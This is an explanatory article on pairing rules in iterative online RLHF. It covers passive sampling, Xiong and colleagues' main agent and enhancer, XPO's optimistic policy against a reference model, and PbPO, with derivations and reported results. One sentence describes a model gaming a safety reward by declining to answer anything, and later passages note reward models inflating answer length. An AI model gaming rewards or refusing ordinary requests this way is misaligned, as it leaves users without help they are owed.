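# Pairing an exploiting response with an exploring response in iterative online RLHF

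## What does iterative online RLHF collect, and why does the choice of pair matter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then raises the probability of responses like the winner and lowers that of responses like the loser. RLHF uses comparisons because raters can usually choose between two texts but struggle to score a single text reliably. It normally follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to instructions.

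Iterative online RLHF collects comparisons in rounds, whereas offline RLHF collects them all before training starts. In each round, the current model writes new responses, a judge compares them, and the model trains on the result before the next round begins. Every round therefore needs a pairing rule, a procedure for producing the two responses the judge compares. The obvious rule is to sample both responses from the current model. Much of the theory since 2023 concerns whether the model would learn more from the same number of labels under a different rule.

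A *policy* is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference model* is the fixed policy that training starts from, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. An *exploiting response* comes from the policy that looks best on the data so far. An *exploring response* comes from a policy that the designer picks because its quality is uncertain or because its responses differ from those of the current best policy.

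### One round of the loop

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote the loop down in a form that later work has adopted. Each round has four steps:

1. Update two policies, π¹ and π², on all the comparisons gathered so far, including any offline dataset that the developers began with.
2. Draw a batch of prompts and sample one response to each prompt from π¹ and one from π².
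3. Ask the judge which response in each pair is better.
4. Add the labelled pairs to the dataset and start again.

The two models that write the responses are called the *behaviour policies*, and they can be identical. The loop collects a list of records, each with a prompt, two responses and a single bit that shows which response won, but not by how much or why.

In industry, people judged the responses. Xiong and colleagues describe Anthropic and Meta as repeating the cycle roughly weekly, with crowdworkers talking to the newest models. Meta began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout. Academic groups can seldom pay for human labelling on this scale. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) instead trained a reward model on open-source preference data and used it in place of human raters, over three rounds of 20,000 prompts each.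 They conjecture that this works because a model that judges responses generalises better than a model that writes them. However, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the learned preferences converge to those of the judge, which here is the proxy.

The word "online" is used for more than one training schedule. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses it only for methods that slightly adjust the reward model and the policy after every batch. It uses "periodic" for methods that collect a large block of comparisons, refit the reward model and then optimise the policy. Iterative online RLHF, as Xiong and colleagues use the term, is closer to the periodic kind.

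Iterative online RLHF collects data in rounds because a fixed dataset covers only the kind of response the old policy wrote, and training moves the new policy far from it. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early work in which the average ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. Comparisons between the starting model's responses may provide little information about text that model would almost never produce.

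### From comparisons to a policy

Turning winners into a training signal takes a model of how the judge decides. Most of the theory assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y), and makes the chance of a win depend only on the *reward gap* between the two responses:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

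When the reward gap between two responses is 0, each is equally likely to be preferred. The better response wins 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 99.3% of the time when it is 5. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this preference model may miss much of what shapes human preference, but consider it a useful approximation.

Training a policy to maximise reward and nothing else tends to go wrong. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward for safety, which a model can maximise by declining to answer anything. The usual target is therefore the *KL-regularised objective*:

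J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another), and β sets the price of moving. The objective has an exact solution:

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. How far the policy departs from the reference model depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of ½ multiplies the odds of the better response by e⁵, about 148. At β = 0.01, the same gap multiplies them by e⁵⁰. Kim and colleagues report that standard implementations usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the optimal policy can favour responses that the reference model hardly ever generates.

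Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it sums over every possible text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π⋆(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

and the Z(x) term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one takes the reward gap. What remains contains only policies. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy by maximum likelihood. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

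−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

DPO uses the policy as its own reward model, so it doesn't need separate stages for reward fitting and reinforcement learning. That simplicity explains why DPO is so widely used in work on iterative RLHF.

Dong and colleagues start each round of DPO training from the previous round's model to save time, but they keep the original π₀ in the loss. Kim and colleagues show that if each round instead measures drift from the previous round's policy, the exponential factors compound, so that after K rounds the policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(K·r/β). With enough rounds, it collapses onto the single highest-reward response.

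### What a single comparison reveals

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every label's probability unchanged. The labels therefore can't determine this shift, but they don't need to, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that the shift doesn't change the optimal policy either. The drawback is that a comparison gives information about a response only relative to the other response in its pair.

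In the extreme case, the two behaviour policies write the same text. The gap is then zero under every reward function, and the label is a coin flip. The DPO loss equals log 2 for every policy, and its gradient is zero because the gradients of log π(y⁺ | x) and log π(y⁻ | x) cancel, so the developers pay for a label that teaches the policy nothing. Dong and colleagues discard identical pairs for this reason. Two responses that differ only by a comma are almost as uninformative.

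A comparison is wasted if the two responses don't differ in substance. Comparing two quite different responses is informative even if the judge likes them equally, because repeated comparisons show that their differences cancel out.

Xiong and colleagues make the idea precise for a simplified reward. Suppose that a list of numbers φ(x, y), the *features*, describes each response, and that the reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. A comparison then bears on the weights only through the feature difference Δ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). The analysis keeps a matrix of past feature differences:

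M = λI + the sum of ΔΔᵀ over all past pairs

where λ is a positive constant and I is the identity matrix. In plain words, M is a running tally of the directions in which past pairs have differed, and by how much. The uncertainty about a new pair is √(Δᵀ M⁻¹ Δ), which is large when the new pair differs in a direction that the tally has barely touched.

In a toy case, the features are length and accuracy, λ is 1, and 99 past pairs each differed by one unit in length and not at all in accuracy. Another pair like these has an uncertainty of 0.1, while a pair that differs by one unit only in accuracy has an uncertainty of 1 and costs the same to label. A pair of identical responses adds nothing to the tally.

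### Passive sampling and its worst case

The default pairing rule, *passive sampling*, draws both responses from the current policy and relies on its randomness for variety. Online DPO works this way. In the version that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, the current model writes two responses, another language model picks the winner, and a DPO update follows.

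Passive sampling needs no extra model or uncertainty estimate, and it often works. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) ran it as a baseline on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with two responses per prompt. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a system's answers with those of a strong competitor. The length-controlled win rate rose from 9.1% before preference training to 23.3% after one round and 27.3% after three.

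*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that passive sampling may never try the best response if the current policy gives it a very small probability. Xie and colleagues prove a formal version of this in their Proposition 2.1. For any β below about 0.18, there is a problem with two possible responses in which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the optimal value of J for up to ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. The probability of this does not shrink as β falls. At β = 0.01, the bound is about 134,000 rounds, which requires as many labels because each round collects one pair.

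The proof uses one prompt with two responses, a better one with reward 1 and a worse one with reward ½. The reference model produces the better response with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), which is about one in 268,000 at β = 0.01. Training can choose between only two policies, the reference model and the true optimum.

In the first round, both responses are drawn from the reference model, and almost certainly both are the worse response. The two responses are then identical, so the DPO loss is log 2 for either candidate policy. Because the loss favors neither, training stays at the reference model, and the second round starts the same way as the first. The chance that a given round produces the better response is at most 2ε, so the chance of never seeing it in 1/(2ε) rounds is about 1/e, or 37%.

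The optimal policy, however, writes the better response almost every time. At β = 0.01, the reward gap multiplies the odds of that response by e⁵⁰, which far outweighs its odds of e⁻¹²·⁵ under the reference model. After a KL penalty of 1/8, the optimal policy has a value of about 7/8, compared with ½ for the reference model. The shortfall in this instance is therefore nearer 3/8, and the theorem's 1/8 is a conservative bound.

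The figure of 134,000 rounds comes from a constructed worst case and is not a forecast. It is extremely sensitive to β. The same formula gives 259 rounds at β = 0.02, six at β = 0.05, and fewer than two at β = 0.1, the value that both Dong and colleagues and Xie and colleagues used in their experiments. The difficulty depends on β relative to the size of the rewards, so a problem with β = 0.1 and rewards ten times larger is as hard as the original at β = 0.01. The example also assumes no learning by analogy. A real model that seldom writes a complete proof probably writes many partial ones, and comparisons among those should help somewhat.

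Kim and colleagues argue that a bound of this kind applies only to the period before the first useful comparison. They study plain on-policy DPO, with both responses from the current policy and no exploration device, under a reward that is linear in features. Their result depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the collected comparisons span the responses or features that the optimal policy depends on. Once each batch exceeds a threshold set by the reference model's coverage, every update yields a policy whose own samples cover the optimum better, and the error shrinks geometrically from round to round. A learner confined to the reference model's samples needs on the order of C/e² labels to reach error e, where C is the threshold. The on-policy learner needs only about C log(1/e) labels, plus a term that does not involve C. Both still need at least C labels to start making progress, and C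 can grow exponentially in the distance between the reference model and the optimum. The two results are therefore compatible, because passive sampling is fast once good responses appear in the batch but can take impractically long to reach that point.

Replacing one of the two draws with a reference-model response does not by itself remove the difficulty either. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, pair the policy that is best on current estimates with the reference model and prove that the total loss relative to the optimum grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. But their bound also has a factor of exp(1/β), which is e¹⁰⁰ at β = 0.01. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) derives a more general lower bound from the same sort of reference model, which puts nearly all its probability on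 a single response and very little on the best one.

### The pairings on offer

According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), early online methods relied mainly on passive sampling, and most of the newer ones add an exploration bonus to a DPO-style loss. A bonus changes which policy the training produces. The pairing rule is a separate choice, which *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) sorts into symmetric and non-symmetric designs. Five rules cover most of the proposals:

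- **Two draws from the current policy.** This is passive sampling, the rule in online DPO.
- **The best policy with an uncertainty-seeking one.** Xiong and colleagues call the exploiting policy the *main agent*. Its partner, the *enhancer*, is a policy whose reward relative to the main agent past comparisons determine poorly.
- **An optimistic policy with the reference model.** Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, trains the policy to act on a favourable reading of the data and compares its response with one from the reference model.
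- **The policy with a periodically updated opponent.** Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, hold the second policy fixed for an interval and then replace it with the newly trained one.
- **The best with the worst of n.** Dong and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt from the current policy, rank them with a reward model, and pair the top response with the bottom one.

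## How does the main-agent-and-enhancer design choose its two responses?

Under passive sampling, one policy has to both write good responses and produce informative comparisons. Xiong and colleagues give these jobs to separate policies. The main agent is the best policy that the comparisons so far support. The enhancer's only job is to write responses that are informative when a judge compares them with the main agent's.

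The developers eventually keep one main agent and discard every enhancer, so a poor response from the enhancer does not harm the final model as long as the label improves the next main agent. Xiong and colleagues therefore measure success only by the main agent's shortfall, J(π⋆) − J(π¹), which gives them much freedom in choosing the enhancer.

### One round, step by step

Each round of their Algorithm 2 starts with a batch of m prompts and all the comparisons collected so far. The algorithm fits the reward by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the feature weights that make the observed wins and losses most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. The main agent, π¹, is the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective with this estimated reward in place of the true one and no bonus for uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues write the KL penalty coefficient as η and use β for a different number,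 introduced below. In principle, DPO on all the comparisons leads to the same policy as π¹.

The enhancer comes next. Let φ(x, π) be the average feature vector of policy π's responses to prompt x. The *relative uncertainty* of π is the uncertainty formula for a single pair, with averages in place of individual responses:

u(π) = √(Δᵀ M⁻¹ Δ), where Δ = φ(x, π) − φ(x, π¹)

M is again the running tally of the directions in which past pairs have differed. (The batched algorithm divides the sum in M by the batch size, which changes the scale of the numbers and nothing else of importance.) The enhancer is the policy with the highest total u over the round's prompts, among the policies that satisfy

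η · KL(π ‖ π¹) ≤ β · u(π)

The left side is the penalty for moving away from the main agent, and the right side is the information gained by moving. The multiplier β converts uncertainty into units of reward. Xiong and colleagues set it high enough that, with high probability, the estimated reward gap between π and the main agent is wrong by at most β · u(π). At least one policy always meets the condition, because both sides are zero for the main agent.

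Sampling and labelling then follow the usual loop. After T rounds, the developers use a validation set to pick the best of the T main agents.

Wins and losses affect the enhancer's objective only by changing the main agent. Otherwise, the objective depends on which responses the judge has already compared. It also compares policies only by their averages, so it can miss differences between individual responses. Suppose the main agent always writes medium-length answers, and another policy writes very long answers half the time and very short ones the other half. Their averages match, so the relative uncertainty u is zero, even though every pair would differ in length. Relative uncertainty can therefore understate how informative a policy's responses would be, but it can't overstate it, because the squared uncertainty of the sampled pairs is on average at least u².

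### A worked example

Suppose the two features are again length and accuracy, and past comparisons have left M = diag(100, 4), which has 100 for length, 4 for accuracy, and zeros elsewhere. This means the judge has compared many pairs that differ in length and few that differ in accuracy. One candidate for the enhancer differs from the main agent by 0.6 in average length, and another differs by 0.6 in average accuracy. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, the condition allows each candidate a KL divergence of up to ten times its uncertainty.

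| Candidate differs in | Δ | Relative uncertainty | Furthest it may lie from the main agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | (0.6, 0) | √(0.36/100) = 0.06 | 0.6 nats |
| Accuracy | (0, 0.6) | √(0.36/4) = 0.30 | 3 nats |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. A typical response from the candidate is about 1.8 times as probable under the candidate as under the main agent at 0.6 nats, and about 20 times as probable at 3 nats. The algorithm thus lets the enhancer move much further from the main agent to gather information about accuracy than about length.

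Each candidate's uncertainty is the most that two reward functions can differ on the reward gap between that candidate and the main agent, if they differ by one unit in total over the past data (the square root of the summed squared differences, including the small λ term). It is 0.30 for the accuracy candidate and 0.06 for the length candidate.

If both candidates stay within their limits, the enhancer is the one that differs in accuracy. A policy that was 0.6 *less* accurate than the main agent would have the same uncertainty, since the formula squares the difference. If the accuracy candidate had a KL divergence of 5 nats from the main agent, the condition would rule it out, and the algorithm would have to use a smaller shift in accuracy. A small enough shift usually meets the condition, because for small shifts the KL divergence shrinks with the square of the shift, while the uncertainty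 shrinks only in proportion to it.

The limits tighten as labels accumulate. If every new pair differed by (0, 0.6), each would add 0.36 to the accuracy entry of M. After 267 pairs, the entry would pass 100, and the uncertainty would have fallen to 0.06 and the limit to 0.6 nats.

The same calculation applies to the two-response problem on which online DPO may stall for 134,000 rounds. With η = 0.01, a policy that nearly always writes the better response lies about 12.5 nats from the initial main agent, so its penalty is 0.01 × 12.5 = 0.125. If each response has its own feature and β and λ are both 1, that policy's relative uncertainty before any comparisons is about √2, or 1.4. This far exceeds the penalty, so the policy becomes the enhancer in the first round. The judge then compares the better response with the worse one almost immediately. The better one wins only 62% of the time, so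 telling them apart reliably might take a hundred or so labels, which is still far fewer than 134,000.

### Why the main agent ends up near the optimum

Lemma 4 in Xiong and colleagues' analysis is that the optimal policy π⋆ stays inside the enhancer's search set in every round, with high probability. The proof is short:

1. Under the true reward, π⋆ has the highest value of J, so its advantage over the main agent is at least zero.
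2. Under the estimated reward, the main agent is optimal, and π⋆ falls short of it by exactly η · KL(π⋆ ‖ π¹).
3. Switching from the estimated reward to the true one changes the comparison between the two policies by at most β · u(π⋆).

The advantage in step 1 is therefore at most β · u(π⋆) − η · KL(π⋆ ‖ π¹). Since the advantage can't be negative, the KL term is at most β · u(π⋆), which is the condition for belonging to the set. Intuitively, if the best policy is far from the main agent, the reward estimate must be wrong about the difference between them, and it can only be badly wrong about differences that past comparisons barely cover.

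The same steps show that the main agent's shortfall is at most β · u(π⋆). We can't compute u(π⋆) because we don't know π⋆, but the enhancer has the highest uncertainty in a set that contains π⋆, so its uncertainty is an upper bound on u(π⋆). The algorithm then collects the enhancer's responses, which lowers that upper bound.

Xiong and colleagues cite a standard result, the elliptical potential lemma, which limits how often the compared pair can have high uncertainty. With two features, λ = 1 and one comparison per round, a pair's uncertainty can exceed 0.5 at most 45 times, however the pairs are chosen. Eventually there must be a round in which even the most uncertain candidate has low uncertainty, and in that round the main agent is close to optimal.

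This argument holds without the KL limit, because a search over all policies would also include π⋆ and the enhancer's uncertainty would still bound the shortfall. Xiong and colleagues add the limit so that the enhancer also converges to the optimum, which matters if real users read both responses, as when a company collects comparisons from a deployed assistant. For the version with one comparison per round, they prove that the combined shortfall of the two policies grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

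### How many comparisons this takes

Theorem 3 puts a number on the argument. With no offline data at all, the algorithm finds a main agent within about ε of the optimal J after on the order of

d² / (γ² ε²)

comparisons, leaving out logarithmic factors. The number of reward features, d, appears twice because the algorithm needs about d log d rounds and about d/(γ²ε²) comparisons in each. The size of the language model doesn't appear at all. Xiong and colleagues take this as a point in favour of reward modelling, since a reward for something like politeness may be far simpler than a model that can write politely.

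The constant γ equals 1/(2 + e^B + e^−B), where B bounds the length of the reward's weight vector. This is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward gap of B. Where the curve is flat, a large change in the gap barely alters the chance of a win, so each label carries little information. The factor 1/γ² is about 26 at B = 1 and about 22,600 at B = 5.

For ten features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's settings give 36 rounds of roughly 26,000 comparisons each, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Reward models built on language models have thousands of features. The bound helps show how the number of comparisons scales, but it is not suitable for setting a labelling budget.

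The batch size determines the other two constants, β and λ. At the size the theorem prescribes, β is about ε times the square root of a logarithm, so larger batches shrink this multiplier and keep the enhancer closer to the main agent. The example above used β = 1 only to simplify the arithmetic. λ, which also shrinks as the batch grows, keeps the uncertainty finite in directions that no comparison has covered.

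The guarantee holds for at least one of the T main agents, not necessarily the last, so the algorithm ends with a validation step. The bound doesn't count the labels used in that step.

The design described so far is what Xiong and colleagues call Option II. Their Option I drops the search and takes the second response from a reference policy, normally the initial model. Theorem 2 covers Option I, and its proof splits the main agent's error into two parts. The first is the error in comparing the main agent with the reference policy, which the new comparisons reduce directly. The second is the error in comparing the optimal policy with the reference policy. The algorithm doesn't sample from the optimal policy, so the offline data must already contain the information needed for this comparison.

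A constant C measures how good the offline dataset's coverage is, with smaller values meaning better coverage. When the offline dataset is about as large as the online one, the number of comparisons needed is on the order of (d² + d·C²)/(γ²ε²). Xiong and colleagues consider equal sizes realistic because Meta started with 1.5 million comparisons for Llama 2 and later added 1.4 million.

Size alone isn't enough, though. Suppose 100 offline comparisons produced the matrix diag(100, 4), and 100 online comparisons will follow. C is 0.6 if the optimum differs from the reference policy by 0.6 in length, but 3 if it differs by 0.6 in accuracy. The formula requires nearly five times as many comparisons in the second case. The bound is conservative because it ignores the coverage that main agents add as they improve. Even so, Option I depends on a property of the offline data that the developers can't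 check without knowing the optimum.

Later theory has weakened the case for a dedicated exploring policy. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) shows that the KL penalty makes learning easier. If the reference policy has good enough coverage, a simple two-stage sampling scheme without explicit exploration needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons once ε is small, instead of 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, that is 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring other factors. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the online problem without an additional coverage assumption.

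In experiments by Wu and colleagues, their greedy method, which has no enhancer, did about as well, statistically, as methods with more elaborate policies. The bound in Theorem 3, however, lacks the exponential dependence on the KL penalty coefficient that makes their bound so large when the coefficient is small. If these bounds reflect practice, an enhancer helps most when the coefficient is small and the reference model rarely generates the best responses.

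### What Xiong and colleagues ran

Their experiments used models that were small even for 2023 and 2024, and tested the overall loop more than the enhancer. The main experiment started from Open-LLaMA-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, and used prompts from Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, replaced human judges, and its scores were treated as the true, or "gold", reward.

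The online method began with 25,000 offline comparisons and added 52,000 new ones, so that its total matched the 77,000 that offline DPO received. Its first iteration was ordinary DPO on the offline pairs. The second and third iterations used Option I, which takes one response from the current model and the other from the initial model. The table includes two versions of RSO, a method that trains a proxy reward model on the offline comparisons and uses it to label the policy's own new responses. Neither version uses new labels from the gold judge.

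| Method | Labels from the gold judge | Gold reward | GPT-4 score against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | none | 0.27 | – |
| Offline DPO | 77,000 offline | 2.15 | 0.50 |
| RSO | 77,000 offline | 2.25 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step RSO | 77,000 offline | 2.59 | 0.57 |
| Current model paired with initial model | 25,000 offline, 52,000 online | 2.67 | 0.65 |

The online method clearly improves on offline DPO, even though Xiong and colleagues strengthened that baseline by using the gold reward to select its best checkpoint. The improvement over multi-step RSO is only 0.08. With GPT-4 as a second judge, the online method led by a wider margin of eight points, but the comparison used only 100 prompts, too few to rule out chance. On prompts from a different dataset, the gold rewards were 2.46 and 2.41.

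Longer answers may explain some of the improvement across iterations. The online model's average length rose from 161 to 263 over three iterations, and reward models often give longer text higher scores. But the final length was close to offline DPO's 241, so length probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two methods.

Xiong and colleagues then scaled up to Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, the enhancer's response was the one that a reward model ranked highest among eight samples from the main agent. After three iterations, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 24.17% on AlpacaEval 2, higher than offline DPO and a method that repeatedly fine-tunes on the best samples. The raw win rate was 30.49%, and the gap suggests that the reward model had again made the answers longer. Another run with a stronger reward model and better prompts reached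 a length-controlled win rate of 34.79%.

The results support collecting fresh comparisons. But neither study included a run with the same number of new labels in which both responses came from the current model, so we can't tell how much the choice of the other policy contributed.

Neither study ran the enhancer that Theorem 3 describes. The formula for u requires fixed features and a reward that is linear in them, but a neural network's features change as it trains. The network's uncertainty has no closed form, and even if it did, the policy that maximises it would be hard to find. Researchers have approximated uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree, but Xiong and colleagues discuss this as a way to make rewards more cautious and did not build an enhancer from it. Best-of-8 keeps the enhancer within 1.2 nats of the main agent, but it selects for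 high reward rather than uncertainty.

### Judges whose preferences go in circles

The Bradley–Terry model implies that preferences are transitive, so if response A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Real judgements can break this rule, especially when they combine the views of different groups of people. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extends the design to such judgements. It replaces the reward with a preference function, which takes a prompt and two responses and gives the probability that one beats the other.

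Without a reward function, there may be no best response. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a policy that always writes A loses to one that always writes C. The goal is instead a *Nash equilibrium*, a policy that no competitor can beat more than half the time after accounting for the KL penalties. If the cycle is symmetric and the reference model gives all three responses equal probability, the equilibrium policy writes each a third of the time.

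The main agent still exploits and the enhancer still explores. The main agent is the equilibrium policy for the preference function that best fits the data. To choose the enhancer, the algorithm considers every preference function that might be the true one. For each, it measures how much the function and the fitted one differ in predicting the outcome between the main agent and a candidate, then divides this by how much the two functions disagree on past comparisons. The candidate's uncertainty is the largest of these ratios. In the Bradley–Terry case with linear rewards, the ratio is at most (1 + e^B) times the relative uncertainty u.

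Ye and colleagues prove that the main agent comes within ε of equilibrium in at least one round. The number of rounds depends on the *eluder coefficient*, which measures how much a learner that has fitted the old comparisons can keep mispredicting new ones. The total number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of that coefficient divided by ε², much as in Theorem 3. The theorem assumes a finite set of candidate preference functions that includes the true one, though the finiteness mainly simplifies the presentation.

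In the basic version, the enhancer can be any policy, with no KL limit, and has no guarantee of its own. An optional KL limit restricts it to a set of policies near the main agent and makes it converge to the equilibrium as well. This set contains the main agent's strongest opponent, which the enhancer now has to cover. A main agent can look unbeatable on the existing data because the data doesn't yet compare it with the policy that beats it.

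Ye and colleagues also replaced the uncertainty search with a heuristic in their experiment. The main agent generated four responses to each prompt, and they used a knockout tournament to choose the enhancer's response from among them. They started from the same 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and ran three iterations, with a preference model based on Llama 3 8B as the judge. They trained the policy with IPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. The online model beat an offline IPO model in 78% of the judge's comparisons, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 17.67%, against 9.36% for offline IPO and 9.33% for offline DPO. As in the earlier study, the baselines were all offline, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tournament.

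### A trained enhancer

The PbPO method in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) is closer to the original design. It compares a response from the previous round's policy with one from an enhancer that maximises relative uncertainty. Jia calls the previous round's policy the "reference policy", but it is the exploiting policy and changes every round, unlike the fixed reference model in DPO.

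PbPO puts no KL limit on the enhancer. It also averages feature differences over prompts before measuring uncertainty, whereas Xiong and colleagues measure uncertainty on each prompt and then sum the results. A policy that wrote longer answers than its partner on half the prompts and shorter answers on the rest could therefore have high uncertainty under Xiong and colleagues' rule and none under PbPO's.

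Jia builds the reward model as a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, which removes part of the computational problem. The features are fixed, so the tally M and the uncertainty formula apply directly. The enhancer is a second 7-billion-parameter model. The likely drawback is that the frozen features may miss differences between responses that matter to the judge, and then exploring in those features won't find them.

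PbPO also differs in its policy update, which considers all the reward functions that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. For each candidate policy, it finds the reward function under which the candidate improves least on the previous policy. It then chooses the policy for which this worst-case improvement is largest. Jia describes this step as a form of exploration, but maximizing the worst case is cautious, and most of the deliberate search for new information comes from the enhancer.

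In theory, PbPO needs on the order of κ²d²/ε² comparisons, which is essentially the rate in Theorem 3 with κ in place of 1/γ. Jia also proves that no algorithm can improve the dependence on d or the number of rounds, but the lower bound lacks the factor κ, which can be large. When the reward is a sum over tokens with separate weights at each position, the upper bound is multiplied by the cube of the response length, which is a factor of a million for 100 tokens.

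The experiments ran for 300 rounds with 32 prompts each, about 9,600 comparisons, and GPT-4 supplied the labels. Jia measured average accuracy on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 65.9 |
| Online DPO | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| Online PPO, following Xiong and colleagues | 49.9 | 67.6 |
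| PbPO, one reward per response | 57.1 | 71.8 |
| PbPO, reward summed over tokens | 57.6 | 72.4 |

PbPO outperforms the online baselines by a large margin, but it differs from them in both the pairing and the update. Two ablations on Llama 2 7B test these changes separately. One removed the enhancer and drew both responses from the previous round's policy, which amounts to passive sampling. This lowered the final accuracy on all four benchmarks that Jia plotted. The other kept the enhancer but replaced the worst-case update with ordinary reward fitting followed by policy optimisation, which lowered accuracy considerably more. In this system, the enhancer improved on passive sampling, but the worst-case update accounted for more of the gain.

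## What changes when an optimistic policy is compared with a fixed reference model?

In the main-agent-and-enhancer design, developers keep the main agent, which exploits, and use the enhancer to explore. In XPO, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, the policy being trained explores instead, because its loss favours policies that predict large improvements the data has not yet ruled out. The other response comes from a fixed reference model, which serves as a baseline. XPO therefore doesn't need to search for an enhancer or compute an uncertainty formula.

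### One round of XPO

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model π₀. Each round then has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt x, and sample a response y from the current policy and a response ỹ from the reference model.
2. Ask the judge which response is better.
3. Add the labelled pair to the data.
4. Choose as the next policy the one that minimises

α · Σ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ) + Σ (DPO loss on pair i)

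The first sum is XPO's addition, weighted by α ≥ 0, and the second is ordinary DPO. Both run over all rounds so far. Because training minimises the total, the first sum lowers the probability of responses that the reference model wrote. At the end, the developers use validation data to pick the best policy from all rounds.

In the first round of the two-response problem on which online DPO can stall, the DPO loss is the same for both candidate policies, the reference model and the true optimum. With the new term added, any positive α selects the optimum, because at β = 0.01 the log-probability of the worse response is almost 0 under the reference model and about −37.5 under the optimum. The judge then compares the better response with the worse one in the second round.

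Optimism would be wrong if the rare response were worse by ½ instead of better. The optimistic policy's implied reward would predict that the rare response wins 62% of comparisons, but it would win only 38%. The policy's DPO loss would average about 0.09 more per comparison than the reference model's, while the new term would lower its total loss by 37.5α per round. Training would return to the reference model only if α were below about 0.0025. With a larger α, the policy would stay optimistic however often the rare response lost.

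### Why lowering those probabilities amounts to optimism

DPO treats each policy as if it were optimal for some reward, namely r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The last term, β log Z(x), is also the highest value that the KL-regularised objective can reach on prompt x under that reward. Averaging the equation over the reference model's responses and rearranging gives

β log Z(x) − E₀[r(x, ỹ)] = −β · E₀[log π(ỹ | x) − log π₀(ỹ | x)]

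where E₀ is the average over responses from the reference model. The left side is the improvement over the reference model that the policy's implied reward predicts, after the KL penalty. On the right side, only log π(ỹ | x) can change during training, and lowering it raises the predicted improvement. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore prefers one that predicts a larger improvement. In the two-response problem, the predicted improvement is zero for the reference model and 0.375 for the optimum.

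The baseline is essential because comparisons don't determine the constant in the reward. Without it, training could increase a bonus for high reward just by adding a million to every response's reward, which would leave the policy unchanged. Subtracting the reference model's average reward cancels the added constant.

The same baseline also explains the choice of pair. Xie and colleagues show that the current policy's shortfall, J(π⋆) − J(π), is the sum of two quantities:

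- the true best improvement over the reference model, minus the improvement that the policy's implied reward predicts;
- the amount by which the implied reward overstates the average reward gap between the policy's response and the reference model's.

Optimism keeps the first quantity close to zero or below it, so the shortfall is at most about as large as the second. This second quantity, the overstatement, concerns the kind of pair that XPO collects. The policy is therefore already near the optimum unless the overstatement is large. In that case, its responses will do worse against the reference model's than predicted, and the labels will correct the reward.

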